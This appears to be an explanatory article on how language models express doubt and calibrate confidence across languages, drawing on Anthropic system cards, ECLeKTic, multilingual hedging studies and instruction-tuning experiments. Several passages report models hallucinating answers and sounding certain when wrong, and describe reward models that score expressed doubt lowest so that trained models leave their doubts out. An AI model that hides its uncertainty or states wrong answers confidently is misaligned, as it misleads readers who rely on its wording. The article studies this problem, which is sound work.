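Anthropic interprets high net scores as a sign of better calibration. This is only partly justified, because the score also rises when a model can answer more questions correctly. A model that never abstains and gets 70% right has a net score of 40 points. A model that can answer only 30% of the questions correctly, and abstains on all the rest, scores 30, even though it abstains exactly when it should.

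Sorting replies into right, wrong and unsure also assumes that every question has an answer. For questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented theory, Anthropic uses a separate test. It asks the model whether the theory exists, then asks how people typically apply it. A model counts as dishonest if it denies that the theory exists but answers the second question as if it did. The early 2026 version had become too easy, with both Opus models tested scoring above 96%. Mythos Preview did best on a harder version, but Anthropic gives no results by language.

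### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Most of these tests are in English. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can recall a fact in languages other than the one in which it probably learned it. For example, Tobias Meister is widely known in Germany as Brad Pitt's usual German dubbing voice. He had an article in the German Wikipedia but in none of the other 11 language editions the researchers compared, so a model may know who he is when asked in German but not in Korean.

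The researchers sampled 100 articles in each of 12 languages from the July 2023 version of Wikipedia: English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish. Each article had at least 100 views that year and no equivalent in the other 11 languages. Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from each article's opening sentences. Human annotators then removed questions about general knowledge, added missing context (such as specifying the Israeli version of the TV series *Survivor*) and checked the translations. This left 384 questions, each in 12 languages, for a total of 4,608.

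Goldman and colleagues report two scores. The transfer score covers only questions that a model answered correctly in the original language, and gives the share of their 12 versions that it also got right. The overall score covers all questions, and counts a version as right only if the model also got the original right. If $K$ is the set of questions answered correctly in the original language and $D$ is the whole set, then

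$$S_{\text{overall}} = \frac{|K|}{|D|} \times S_{\text{transfer}}$$

Dividing the overall score by the transfer score therefore gives the model's accuracy in the original language, shown in the table's first column of figures.

| Model | Right in the original language | Transfer score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
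| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

The transfer score includes the original language, where it is 100% by definition. Gemini 2.0 Pro recalled about 62% of the facts in the other languages alone. All of these models are now out of date.

Facts transferred better between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian (with only 16 German questions in the set) and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Facts also carried over more often from Hindi articles to other languages (78.6% of the time on average) than from other languages to Hindi (59.6%). If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model asked in Japanese about a Portuguese topic should usually abstain, even when it could answer correctly in Portuguese.

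Increasing model size didn't solve this. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, those with more parameters got more facts right in the original language, but the share of those facts that transferred to other languages rose by only about 7 percentage points between the 14-billion-parameter model and one about five times as large.

Hints helped Gemini 2.0 Flash recall some of the missing facts. When Goldman and colleagues told it which language a question came from, its overall score rose from 34.5% to 41.4%. Adding the title of the article in that language raised the score to 47.4%. So a model that answers "I don't know" in Korean may be right that it can't recall the fact without help, but still be able to recall it with a small hint.

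Goldman and colleagues counted only right answers, so "I don't know" scored the same as a made-up name. They also gave the models only the question, without saying that they could abstain. Their results therefore measure what models know in each language. Testing whether models admit ignorance requires grading "I don't know" separately from wrong answers.

### Anthropic's multilingual results

Anthropic did this in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. It used only questions in the language of the source article, such as Hindi questions about a Hindi article. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest net score of the models tested. At a higher effort level, it got the most answers right, but its net score was slightly lower, as on the English tests.

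For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic switched to the full set, including the translations, which is a harder test. The February version measured whether a model can answer questions about local facts in the local language. In the full set, 11 of every 12 questions are translations, so it mostly measures whether a model can recall those facts in another language and admits it when it can't. The two models' results therefore can't show whether honesty outside English improved between them.

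In its cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, published from June to September, Anthropic measured factual honesty on AA-Omniscience but left out the multilingual test. The cards do report multilingual accuracy, including on Global-MMLU, which gives no credit for abstaining. The finding that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 comes from English questions. If the model answers as readily in languages where it knows less, its extra answers in those languages would be wrong more often than right.

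If ECLeKTic were revived for new models, its results might also be less reliable. It relies on articles that existed in only one language in 2023, and Wikipedia's editors may have translated some of them since. Opus 5 has training data up to May 2026, so it might answer a Korean question about Tobias Meister from a Korean text, without transferring knowledge from German.

### Did Mythos Preview abstain on the right questions?

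Anthropic presents Mythos Preview's ECLeKTic results in a chart. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial set of notes on the card, gives the values as 12.1% incorrect and 55.2% unsure, which leaves 32.7% correct. The notes also give figures for 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult English questions, so the two can be compared. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Accuracy of attempted answers | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
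|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard, in English | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 69% | 68% |
| ECLeKTic, in 12 languages | 32.7% | 12.1% | 55.2% | 73% | 18% |

On ECLeKTic, Mythos Preview attempted 44.8% of the questions and got 73% of those right. Of the 67.3% of questions it didn't answer correctly, it answered 18% wrongly and admitted doubt on the rest. It abstained about four times as often as on the English test but was about as accurate on the questions it attempted. One would expect this if the model applied a similar threshold for answering to harder questions.

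The notes call this result "well-calibrated rather than overconfident". The rates don't establish that, because they don't show how Mythos Preview would have done on the questions it declined. Let $g$ be the share of those questions it would have got right if it had been made to answer. Its accuracy on the whole test would then have been

$$32.7\% + 55.2\% \times g$$

The same published rates fit very different values of $g$. The table gives three, each with its AUROC when an attempted answer counts as confident and an abstention counts as not confident.

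| Right answers if made to answer the declined questions ($g$) | Accuracy on the whole test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.5% | 87% |
| 30% | 49.3% | 71% |
| 73% | 73.0% | 50% |

In the top row, the model declined almost only questions it couldn't answer. In the bottom row, it would have been as accurate on the questions it declined as on those it attempted, so its choice of which to decline was no better than random. By declining, it would also have missed about 40 right answers in every 100 questions. Anthropic could tell these cases apart by asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer.

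Older results suggest that $g$ wasn't close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 34.4% overall in the test by Goldman and colleagues. That score counts a translated question only if the model also got the original right, so its plain accuracy was at least 34.4%, higher than the 32.7% of the much stronger Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview could have got half of the test right, it would have got about 31% of the questions it declined right.

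This comparison assumes that the two groups graded answers the same way. Goldman and colleagues gave their grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the relevant Wikipedia text, and Anthropic's grader may have been stricter. Anthropic may also have encouraged the models to abstain, which would lower the share of right answers without any change in knowledge.

The chart's labels may also be wrong. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a different chart in the same part of the card seems to show Mythos Preview hallucinating the most, while the surrounding text suggests the opposite. The author suspects a labeling mistake. If "correct" and "unsure" are also swapped on the ECLeKTic chart, Mythos Preview got 55.2% right, which would be less surprising for such a strong model. The card's text doesn't settle this, so the percentages are provisional.

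Even if these figures are right, they are averages over 12 languages. Only one question in twelve is in its original language, so the model's overall accuracy on the translated questions must have been between 27% and 36%. But its accuracy and abstention rate in any one language could be far from the average. For example, it might abstain on most of the Hebrew questions it can't answer and guess on most of the Indonesian ones.

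### Languages with less text

ECLeKTic includes none of the African languages in which Sonnet 4.6 did worst. A model should abstain more often in languages in which it knows less. Based on its scores corrected for guessing, Sonnet 4.6 should abstain on about 10% of the Global-MMLU questions in English and 31% in Igbo.

The same abstention rate in every language would therefore be a bad sign. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions in English and 50 in Swahili, and declines 15 in each language, always ones it doesn't know:

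| Language | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of attempted answers | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 5 | 15 | 94% | 25% |
| Swahili | 50 | 35 | 15 | 59% | 70% |

Swahili speakers would see "I don't know" exactly as often as English speakers but get seven times as many wrong answers, so a developer who looked only at the abstention rate would miss the difference.

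Abstaining more often won't fix this if the model can't tell which of its Swahili answers are wrong. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested existing methods, developed mainly for English, for deciding when a model should abstain. Performance differed by up to 20.5% between high-resource and low-resource languages. The researchers suggest that the models' calibration and reasoning get worse outside a few well-resourced languages, which would make the signals these methods use less reliable.

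That fits the weaker discrimination of Llama 3.1 8B outside English. Both findings come from older models, so the size of the gap may have changed. A stronger model can answer more questions in Yoruba, but it still has to recognize which ones to decline.

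## Do expressions of doubt change with the language?

Models word their doubts differently in different languages. When researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to comment on its own answers, it hedged far more in Japanese than in English, and in Mandarin it mostly sounded certain. People who speak these languages differ in similar ways, so more hedging doesn't necessarily mean more doubt. Readers' reactions to hedges also vary by language.

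### What developers ask for and what raters prefer

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks for a model that is exceptionally helpful and also honest. The constitution names warmth, caution and honesty among Claude's core values, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) that it doesn't specify how they should vary between languages. It therefore doesn't settle whether Claude should hedge more in Japanese than in English.

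Post-training can discourage models from expressing honest doubt, because it relies on human ratings. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 in English. The versions without RLHF, the training on human ratings, expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the versions with it expressed certainty more often.

To find out why, the researchers tested a reward model, a program developers use during training to score replies by predicting how people would rate them. They gave it questions about capital cities, with answers that opened in different ways. Plain openings such as "The answer is" averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. A model trained on these scores would learn to leave out its doubts, and would score highest by not mentioning its confidence at all.

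The human ratings behind the reward model show a much weaker preference against doubt. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters weren't favoring confident wording. Some raters may have rejected hedged texts because they were wrong. In the same paper, nine models from 2023 got 32% of their hedged answers right and 53% of their strongly worded ones, so a rater who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected more hedged answers.

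The models rarely expressed doubt without being asked. Only 5% of their answers contained an epistemic marker when the prompt didn't ask for one, compared with about 65% when it did.

### Claude in 20 languages

Anthropic's July 2026 study covers newer models and real conversations. It starts from a list of 3,307 values, which are considerations that a reply states or demonstrates, such as transparency. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) compiled the list in *Values in the Wild* from the replies of Claude 3 and 3.5 models in 700,000 conversations, which Anthropic sampled in one week of February 2025.

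For the new study, Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which the user had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and on the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 broader ones, and Claude labeled each as present or absent in every conversation. They then used a statistical method to group the values by how often they occurred together, which produced four axes.

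| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages closest to the first end | Languages closest to the second end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Harm reduction, responsible guidance | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
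| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization | Dutch | Indonesian |

The last axis is the closest to expressed doubt. Anthropic describes it as whether Claude emphasizes its uncertainty or gives a more polished and confident answer. Claude's answers differed most between languages on this axis and on the one for warmth versus rigor. In Dutch, Claude was more likely to admit its errors. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so the differences shouldn't simply come from speakers of different languages asking for different things.

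These positions are averages relative to the rest of the sample, so Claude can lean towards execution in Indonesian and still admit doubt in a large share of its Indonesian replies. hilaryan (2026) overstates the Indonesian result in *One Model, Many Personalities*, a product manager's commentary on the study, by summarizing it as Claude doing what users ask without flagging its uncertainty.

The differences between models give an idea of what a lean amounts to. On the axis of deference or caution, Opus 4.7 was on average 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. That makes a gap of 0.38. If positions within each model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one is

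$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.38}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 61\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. With no difference between the models, it would be 50%. Anthropic itself calls the differences between models small compared with the variation between conversations. A gap of this size between Dutch and Indonesian would leave plenty of Indonesian replies more candid than the typical Dutch one.

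Models also differ in how much doubt they express. Opus 4.7 leaned towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution, which fits users' comments that Opus 4.7 hedges more.

Anthropic didn't measure whether any reply was correct, and for subjective tasks it often couldn't have, so the study can't show whether Claude was overconfident in Indonesian or too hesitant in Dutch.

The labels may also be biased. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned them. If Sonnet detects intellectual humility more readily in Dutch than in Indonesian, the results would show a difference even between equally humble replies. Anthropic checked for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, but doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

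The four axes together account for only about 15% of the variation between replies that is left after the controls. According to The Decoder, candor and execution could also occur in the same conversation, so a reply could be both polished and open about its doubts. A language in the middle of the axis between candor and execution might have many such replies, or many that are neither.

### Hedging in five languages

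Real conversations differ in more than language, so a fair comparison needs the same questions in each language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) used 7,494 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The Japanese version was a machine translation checked by people. Google Translate produced the French, German and Mandarin versions.

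The models were GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. Models seldom express certainty or doubt unprompted, so the researchers included ten solved examples in each prompt. Each example had a comment on its answer, and five of the comments were certain ("It must be C") and five uncertain ("It might be B"). To get native wording, the researchers had ten people per language each write five expressions of certainty and five of doubt, then used the most common ones.

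Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's expressions from 1 to 7. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 or 7 as strong. The researchers trained classifiers on these ratings to label the Llama answers.

Linguists have found that Japanese speakers hedge a lot, that English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions of confidence, and that German and Mandarin speakers use more strong ones. GPT-4o broadly followed these norms. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak, compared with 4% in English and 9% in French. Strong expressions made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. The balance of certain and uncertain examples can't explain these differences, because it was the same in every prompt.

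Close translations of a phrase didn't always get the same rating. The French ("Je pense que c'est") and German equivalents of "I think it's" counted as moderate, but the Japanese "da to omou" counted as weak. "It is likely" and its French counterpart were moderate, while the German "Wahrscheinlich ist es" was weak. A developer who translated an English scale of markers word for word would therefore get some of the strengths wrong.

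The 80% for Mandarin is less certain than the other figures. Raters agreed least in Mandarin, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.45 in English. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) In all five languages, most disagreements were about whether an expression was moderate or strong, and the 80% depends on that distinction.

These shares also leave out every answer without a marker. GPT-4o followed the examples and added one in 77% of its Japanese answers, but in only 29% of its English ones and 23% of its Mandarin ones. It therefore hedged in roughly 45% of all its Japanese answers ($0.77 \times 0.59$) and about 1% of its English ones ($0.29 \times 0.04$). This relative difference is larger than the one between the shares, at least when a prompt asks for markers. Rathi and colleagues didn't measure how much GPT-4o hedges by default in each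 language.

### How much of the difference is lower accuracy?

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. But it was also less accurate in Mandarin overall, so some of the increase would have occurred even if its wording had matched its accuracy equally well in both languages. The table compares each model's error rate on strongly worded answers with its error rate on all answers. Rathi and colleagues don't list Llama's Mandarin figure for strongly worded answers.

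| Language | GPT-4o, all answers | GPT-4o, strongly worded | Llama 3.1 70B, all answers | Llama 3.1 70B, strongly worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 11.3% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| French | 23.7% | 16.0% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| German | 22.2% | 15.4% | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Japanese | 22.9% | 14.9% | 54.1% | 53.1% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 18% | 44.4% | – |

For Llama, lower accuracy explains nearly all of the difference between languages. In all four languages, its strongly worded answers were wrong about as often as its answers overall, so strong wording did not indicate whether an answer was right. The smaller Llama showed the same pattern.

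GPT-4o's strong wording did carry some information. In English, its strongly worded answers were wrong only 0.59 times as often as its answers in general. If that ratio had held in Mandarin, the error rate would have been

$$24.25\% \times \frac{11.26}{19.04} \approx 14.3\%$$

That is 3 points above English, and the actual difference is almost 7, so on this assumption lower accuracy explains a little under half of the increase. Another reasonable assumption is that a drop in accuracy adds the same number of points to every group of answers. Lower accuracy would then explain 5 of the 7 points in Mandarin, and nearly all of the increase in French and Japanese. Either way, some of the Mandarin increase seems to come from GPT-4o using strong wording less selectively.

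Both estimates are rough because the general error rate covers all questions, while the other covers only answers with a strong marker. GPT-4o added markers to fewer than a third of its answers in English and Mandarin, and the questions it answered that way may not have been typical.

How often a model uses strong wording matters at least as much as how often that wording is wrong. Of every 100 GPT-4o answers with a marker, about 5 in English were both strongly worded and wrong ($0.42 \times 11.3$), compared with 8 in German and 14 in Mandarin. A Mandarin reader would therefore see about three times as many confident mistakes as an English reader, although strongly worded answers were wrong only about 1.6 times as often in Mandarin.

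The prompts may have made the markers less informative. In the English examples, doubtful comments follow correct answers. One example correctly answers that the Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact left Poland open to invasion by both signatories, then comments that there is "a possibility" that this is the answer. A model that imitates such examples learns to vary its tone but not to hedge when it's likely to be wrong. The results can still be compared between languages, since the examples used the same questions in all of them, but they are weaker evidence of how well a model could match its wording to its accuracy if it had better examples. Even with good examples, a marker's accuracy can shift from one subject to another, as Liu and colleagues found in English.

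### How bilingual readers respond

More hedging in Japanese should protect Japanese readers from wrong answers if they take the hedges seriously. Rathi and colleagues tested this with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak markers in that language.

Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer. Participants chose whether to use the AI's response or look up the answer later. Of the 30 openings in each language, 5 were strong, 15 moderate, 5 weak and 5 plain. Because the same person answered in both languages, a general tendency to trust or distrust would affect both halves of the comparison.

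Participants relied more on answers with weak, moderate and strong markers in Japanese than in English. Reliance on answers with weak and moderate markers in German and French didn't differ significantly from English, but participants relied somewhat less on answers with strong markers in German. Rathi and colleagues conclude that readers discount Japanese hedges, and that this cancels out the benefit of the extra hedging in Japanese.

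An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in each language. In English it hedges 10 of them. Readers rely on 20% of hedged answers and 70% of the rest, so they accept 65 wrong answers ($2 + 63$). In Japanese it hedges 60. If readers reacted as they do in English, they would accept only 40 ($12 + 28$). But if they rely on 50% of hedged answers and 80% of the rest, they accept 62 ($30 + 32$), almost as many as in English.

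The researchers plot how much people relied on hedged answers but don't give figures, so the size of the real offset is hard to judge. They give figures for strong markers and multiply them by GPT-4o's error rate to estimate the chance that a reader relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers rely on a strongly worded answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
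| A strongly worded GPT-4o answer is wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

By this estimate, the risk is nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. More of the difference comes from the model's error rate, which is 1.32 times as high in Japanese, than from readers' reliance, which is 1.19 times as high. Multiplying the two also assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. That was true in the experiment, where they couldn't see the answers, but someone who reads a full reply may notice a mistake.

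The English column averages over all three groups of bilinguals, so comparisons with it are less reliable. French speakers' reliance on strong answers is 12 points below the English average, but the researchers found that people perceive French markers roughly as they do English ones. The French speakers were probably just more cautious in both languages. Some of the Japanese figure could also reflect who took part, although the same people did rely on answers more in Japanese than in English.

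The estimate applies only to answers with strong markers, which were less common in Japanese. At most 41% of GPT-4o's Japanese markers were strong, since 59% were weak. Out of 100 answers with a marker, a Japanese reader would therefore rely on at most 5 that were strongly worded and wrong ($0.41 \times 11.7 = 4.8$). The same calculation gives 3 in English and 5 in German, so by this count Japanese readers would rely on no more of these answers than German readers. Counting wrong answers with a hedge would raise the totals, probably more in Japanese.

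"Discounting" may also be too specific a word for what the readers did. They relied more on strong markers in Japanese too, and those markers express no doubt to discount. They may have trusted any comment on confidence more in Japanese, whether positive or negative.

Plain answers, which have no marker of confidence or doubt, are a bigger problem than hedged ones. Across languages, people tended to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. In the English study by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 25 participants in the United States relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strongly worded ones, and looked up about 90% of hedged answers. Models usually answer plainly unless someone asks for a marker, so a typical wrong answer looks certain to readers in all of these languages.

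### Readers can learn what a marker means

Participants in the bilingual experiment never found out whether the AI was right, but regular users sometimes do and may adjust how much they rely on it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested this in English by having people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI agent. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead earned nothing. After each round, players learned whether they had made the right choice.

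When the agent used strong markers only for right answers and weak markers only for wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the answers with strong markers and almost none of those with weak markers.

In two other versions of the game, the agent misused markers five times during the first 20 rounds and was then accurate for the remaining 30. One agent wrongly sounded certain and the other wrongly sounded unsure:

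| Agent's early mistakes | Players' right choices, early rounds | Players' right choices, later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Unsure about right answers | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered fully after an agent hedged too much, but not after one sounded too certain. After the overconfident agent, they also relied more on hedged answers, even though all of those answers were wrong. Five misleading answers apparently made all the confidence markers less useful to them.

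If Japanese readers react the same way, frequent hedging on right answers would be a fairly mild problem, as long as the model's wording later becomes accurate. The study doesn't establish that they do, because it covered only English and people in the United States, with 25 players in each version. In ordinary use, people may also never learn that an answer was wrong, so they have less chance to correct their impression.

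### Should doubt follow local convention?

There are good reasons for a model to hedge more in some languages. A Japanese reader may find an English-style "It's definitely B" rude or odd, and hilaryan argues that imposing English-style rigor on every language would itself be a bias. But hilaryan also warns that some of the variation is almost certainly an accident of which training text was available, and that it takes people who know the language to tell accidental differences from appropriate ones. Anthropic hasn't decided how much variation is desirable, and says that deciding would require weighing the views of each language's speakers.

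A model's hedge is often the only warning a reader gets that an answer may be wrong. If a model follows convention and puts "I think" before every answer, the phrase can't show which answers are doubtful. A Japanese speaker can often tell a polite hedge from a real one by knowing the person or hearing their tone of voice, but someone reading a model's reply has neither of these clues.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because how often a model hedges is separate from how well its hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones. For example, a model might get 75 of 100 answers right and hedge on 60 of the 100, which is close to the share of hedges among GPT-4o's Japanese markers.

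| Right answers it hedges | Wrong answers it hedges | Accuracy when hedged | Accuracy when not hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 75% | 75% |
| 37.5 of 75 | 22.5 of 25 | 62.5% | 93.8% |

The model sounds equally modest in both rows. In the upper row, its hedges only convey politeness, so readers can ignore them without losing information. In the lower row, an answer without a hedge is reliably safe to trust, so the model follows the Japanese norm and still warns its readers. GPT-4o's Japanese answers are closer to the upper row, because Rathi and colleagues found that the model was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording.

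A model could follow each language's conventions for expressing doubt and still match the strength of its wording to its accuracy. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, it would choose whichever phrase readers of that language take to mean about 70%. That might be "It is likely" in English and something other than the literal translation in German, since raters judged that translation to be weaker. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, offers some evidence that a model can change how it says something without changing what it says. When he added cultural context to questions about values, Claude Sonnet framed its answers differently but took the same positions.

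This approach needs data on how readers interpret each phrase in every language. Ratings of a phrase's strength aren't enough. Japanese raters classed "da to omou" as weak, but if readers still rely on answers that contain it, it will often fail to warn them. Percentages avoid the translation problem, since 70% is the same number in Japanese and German, but a model's percentages can be less accurate outside English.

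GPT-4o was right 81% of the time in English and 76% in Mandarin, so Mandarin readers should rely on it a little less than English readers.

### Warnings about the language itself

A model can also express doubt about its ability in a language, for example by telling an Igbo speaker that its Igbo is weaker than its English. This warning would have been justified for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 16 points lower in Igbo than in English on Global-MMLU. Researchers could check such warnings by asking a model to rank its languages, or to estimate its accuracy in each, and comparing its answers with its scores on the same questions in every language.

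A model that repeats its developer's list of supported languages could easily give the wrong ranking of its accuracy across languages. Meta lists German among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports, but not Japanese or Mandarin. In the test by Rathi and colleagues, the 70B model got 46% of the questions right in Japanese and 56% in Mandarin, compared with 34% in German.

The German result may not reflect how well Llama knows German. GPT-4o got 78% right on the same German questions, so the translations were usable. The smaller Llama got 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something about the German prompt or its format confused both Llama models. This also makes it harder for a model to describe its own accuracy across languages, because that accuracy depends on the task and the prompt, and no single ranking of languages would always be right.

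A new model may also have learned outdated descriptions of language models from its training data. Text from before 2025 correctly describes them as weak in Yoruba. If Claude Fable 5.2 warned users that it was weak in Yoruba, the warning would be mostly wrong, because its Global-MMLU score in Yoruba is within 1.5% of its English score.

Even an accurate warning that a model is less reliable in a particular language has limited use, because it doesn't tell readers which answers to check. It would most help people who can choose which language to ask in. A bilingual reader who learned that Sonnet 4.6 does better in English could ask in English instead, at least on subjects that English text covers well.

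## Why does confidence go wrong outside English?

Models get more questions wrong in most languages other than English, and their confidence often doesn't fall to match. Researchers have looked for the reason in post-training examples, the model's last layers and the way it splits words into tokens. Only a few studies changed one of these and measured confidence before and after. The others compared languages or models that differ in many ways, so they can't separate one cause from another.

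### Training on example answers

The most direct experiment is in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They took three models trained only on raw text and trained them further on example instructions and answers in high-resource languages. This step, called instruction tuning, is usually the first part of post-training. They tested the models before and after tuning on Global-MMLU, in 42 languages, and on MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options per question, in 29. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the option it selected.

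The table shows averages over the 42 languages of Global-MMLU. OpenHermes and Tulu 3 are the two collections of examples, and the last column is for a variant of the training called label smoothing.

| Model | Examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 32.6% | 35.9% | 5.1 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
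| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 4.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 43.1% | 44.0% | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

Calibration got worse in all six cases. Llama's accuracy rose by less than a point while its ECE tripled. In Yoruba, which wasn't in the tuning data, accuracy stayed about the same but confidence rose in all three models. Examples in one language can therefore make a model more confident in another without making it more accurate there.

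The jump in Gemma's ECE after tuning is less serious than it looks. Its ECE was low before tuning because the model was close to guessing, as Llama was in Lao.

The results on MMLU-ProX are less clear. Tuning raised average accuracy by 4 to 12 points, and Mistral's ECE fell from 15 points to about 13.

The same models answered the same questions before and after tuning, so the tuning must have caused the change in confidence. This shows that tuning can raise confidence in languages it doesn't cover. But Huang and colleagues didn't tune any model on Yoruba or on an even mix of languages for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether adding examples in the missing languages would have done less harm. They suggest that tuning makes the model's internal representations of different prompts more alike, which earlier theoretical work links to poor calibration, but they don't test this.

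### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 100% for the token that actually comes next and 0% for every other token. The model's error keeps falling as its probability for the correct token approaches 100%, so training pushes its confidence up even when it already gives that token the highest probability.

Label smoothing makes the target less extreme. If $y$ is the right token, $K$ is the number of possible tokens and $\beta$ is the amount of smoothing, the target for token $k$ is

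$$q_k = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{I}\{k = y\} + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the target for the right token is just over 90%. The error score is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the targets, so a model that goes on to 99% now gets a worse score.

With this change, average ECE on Global-MMLU returned to between 3 and 5 points for all three models, and accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary tuning. On MMLU-ProX, smoothing lowered ECE by 0.6 to 8.4 points. It needed no examples in low-resource languages.

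Smoothing discourages high confidence everywhere, though, regardless of which answers are likely to be wrong. This lowers an overconfident model's ECE but may not help a Yoruba speaker decide which answers to check.

### Reading confidence before the final layer

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. To choose a word, the model normally uses only the last layer's hidden state, which it multiplies by a table of learned numbers, $W$, to get a raw score for every token.

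Zhou and colleagues used the same table to read confidence from the earlier layers:

1. They ran the model on a multiple-choice question and noted the option $\hat{y}$ that it chose at the final layer.
2. At each layer $\ell$, they multiplied the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ by $W$ and applied softmax, which gave the probabilities the model would have produced if it had stopped there.
3. They took the probability of $\hat{y}$ as that layer's confidence, $c_\ell = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h}_\ell)_{\hat{y}}$.
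4. They calculated the ECE of these confidences against whether $\hat{y}$ was right.

Taking the confidence from a different layer changes neither the answer nor the accuracy. If a model chooses B with 30% probability at layer 32 but gave B 50% at layer 29, the two layers give different estimates of how likely B is to be right.

In English, Llama's calibration improved with depth and was best at the final layer. In most other languages, it was best at layer 24 or later, then got worse toward the final layer. Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) at layer 29 was more than 13 points lower than at the final layer in German and more than 16 points lower in Hindi, but slightly higher in English. The other model families followed the same pattern in most languages, as did Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

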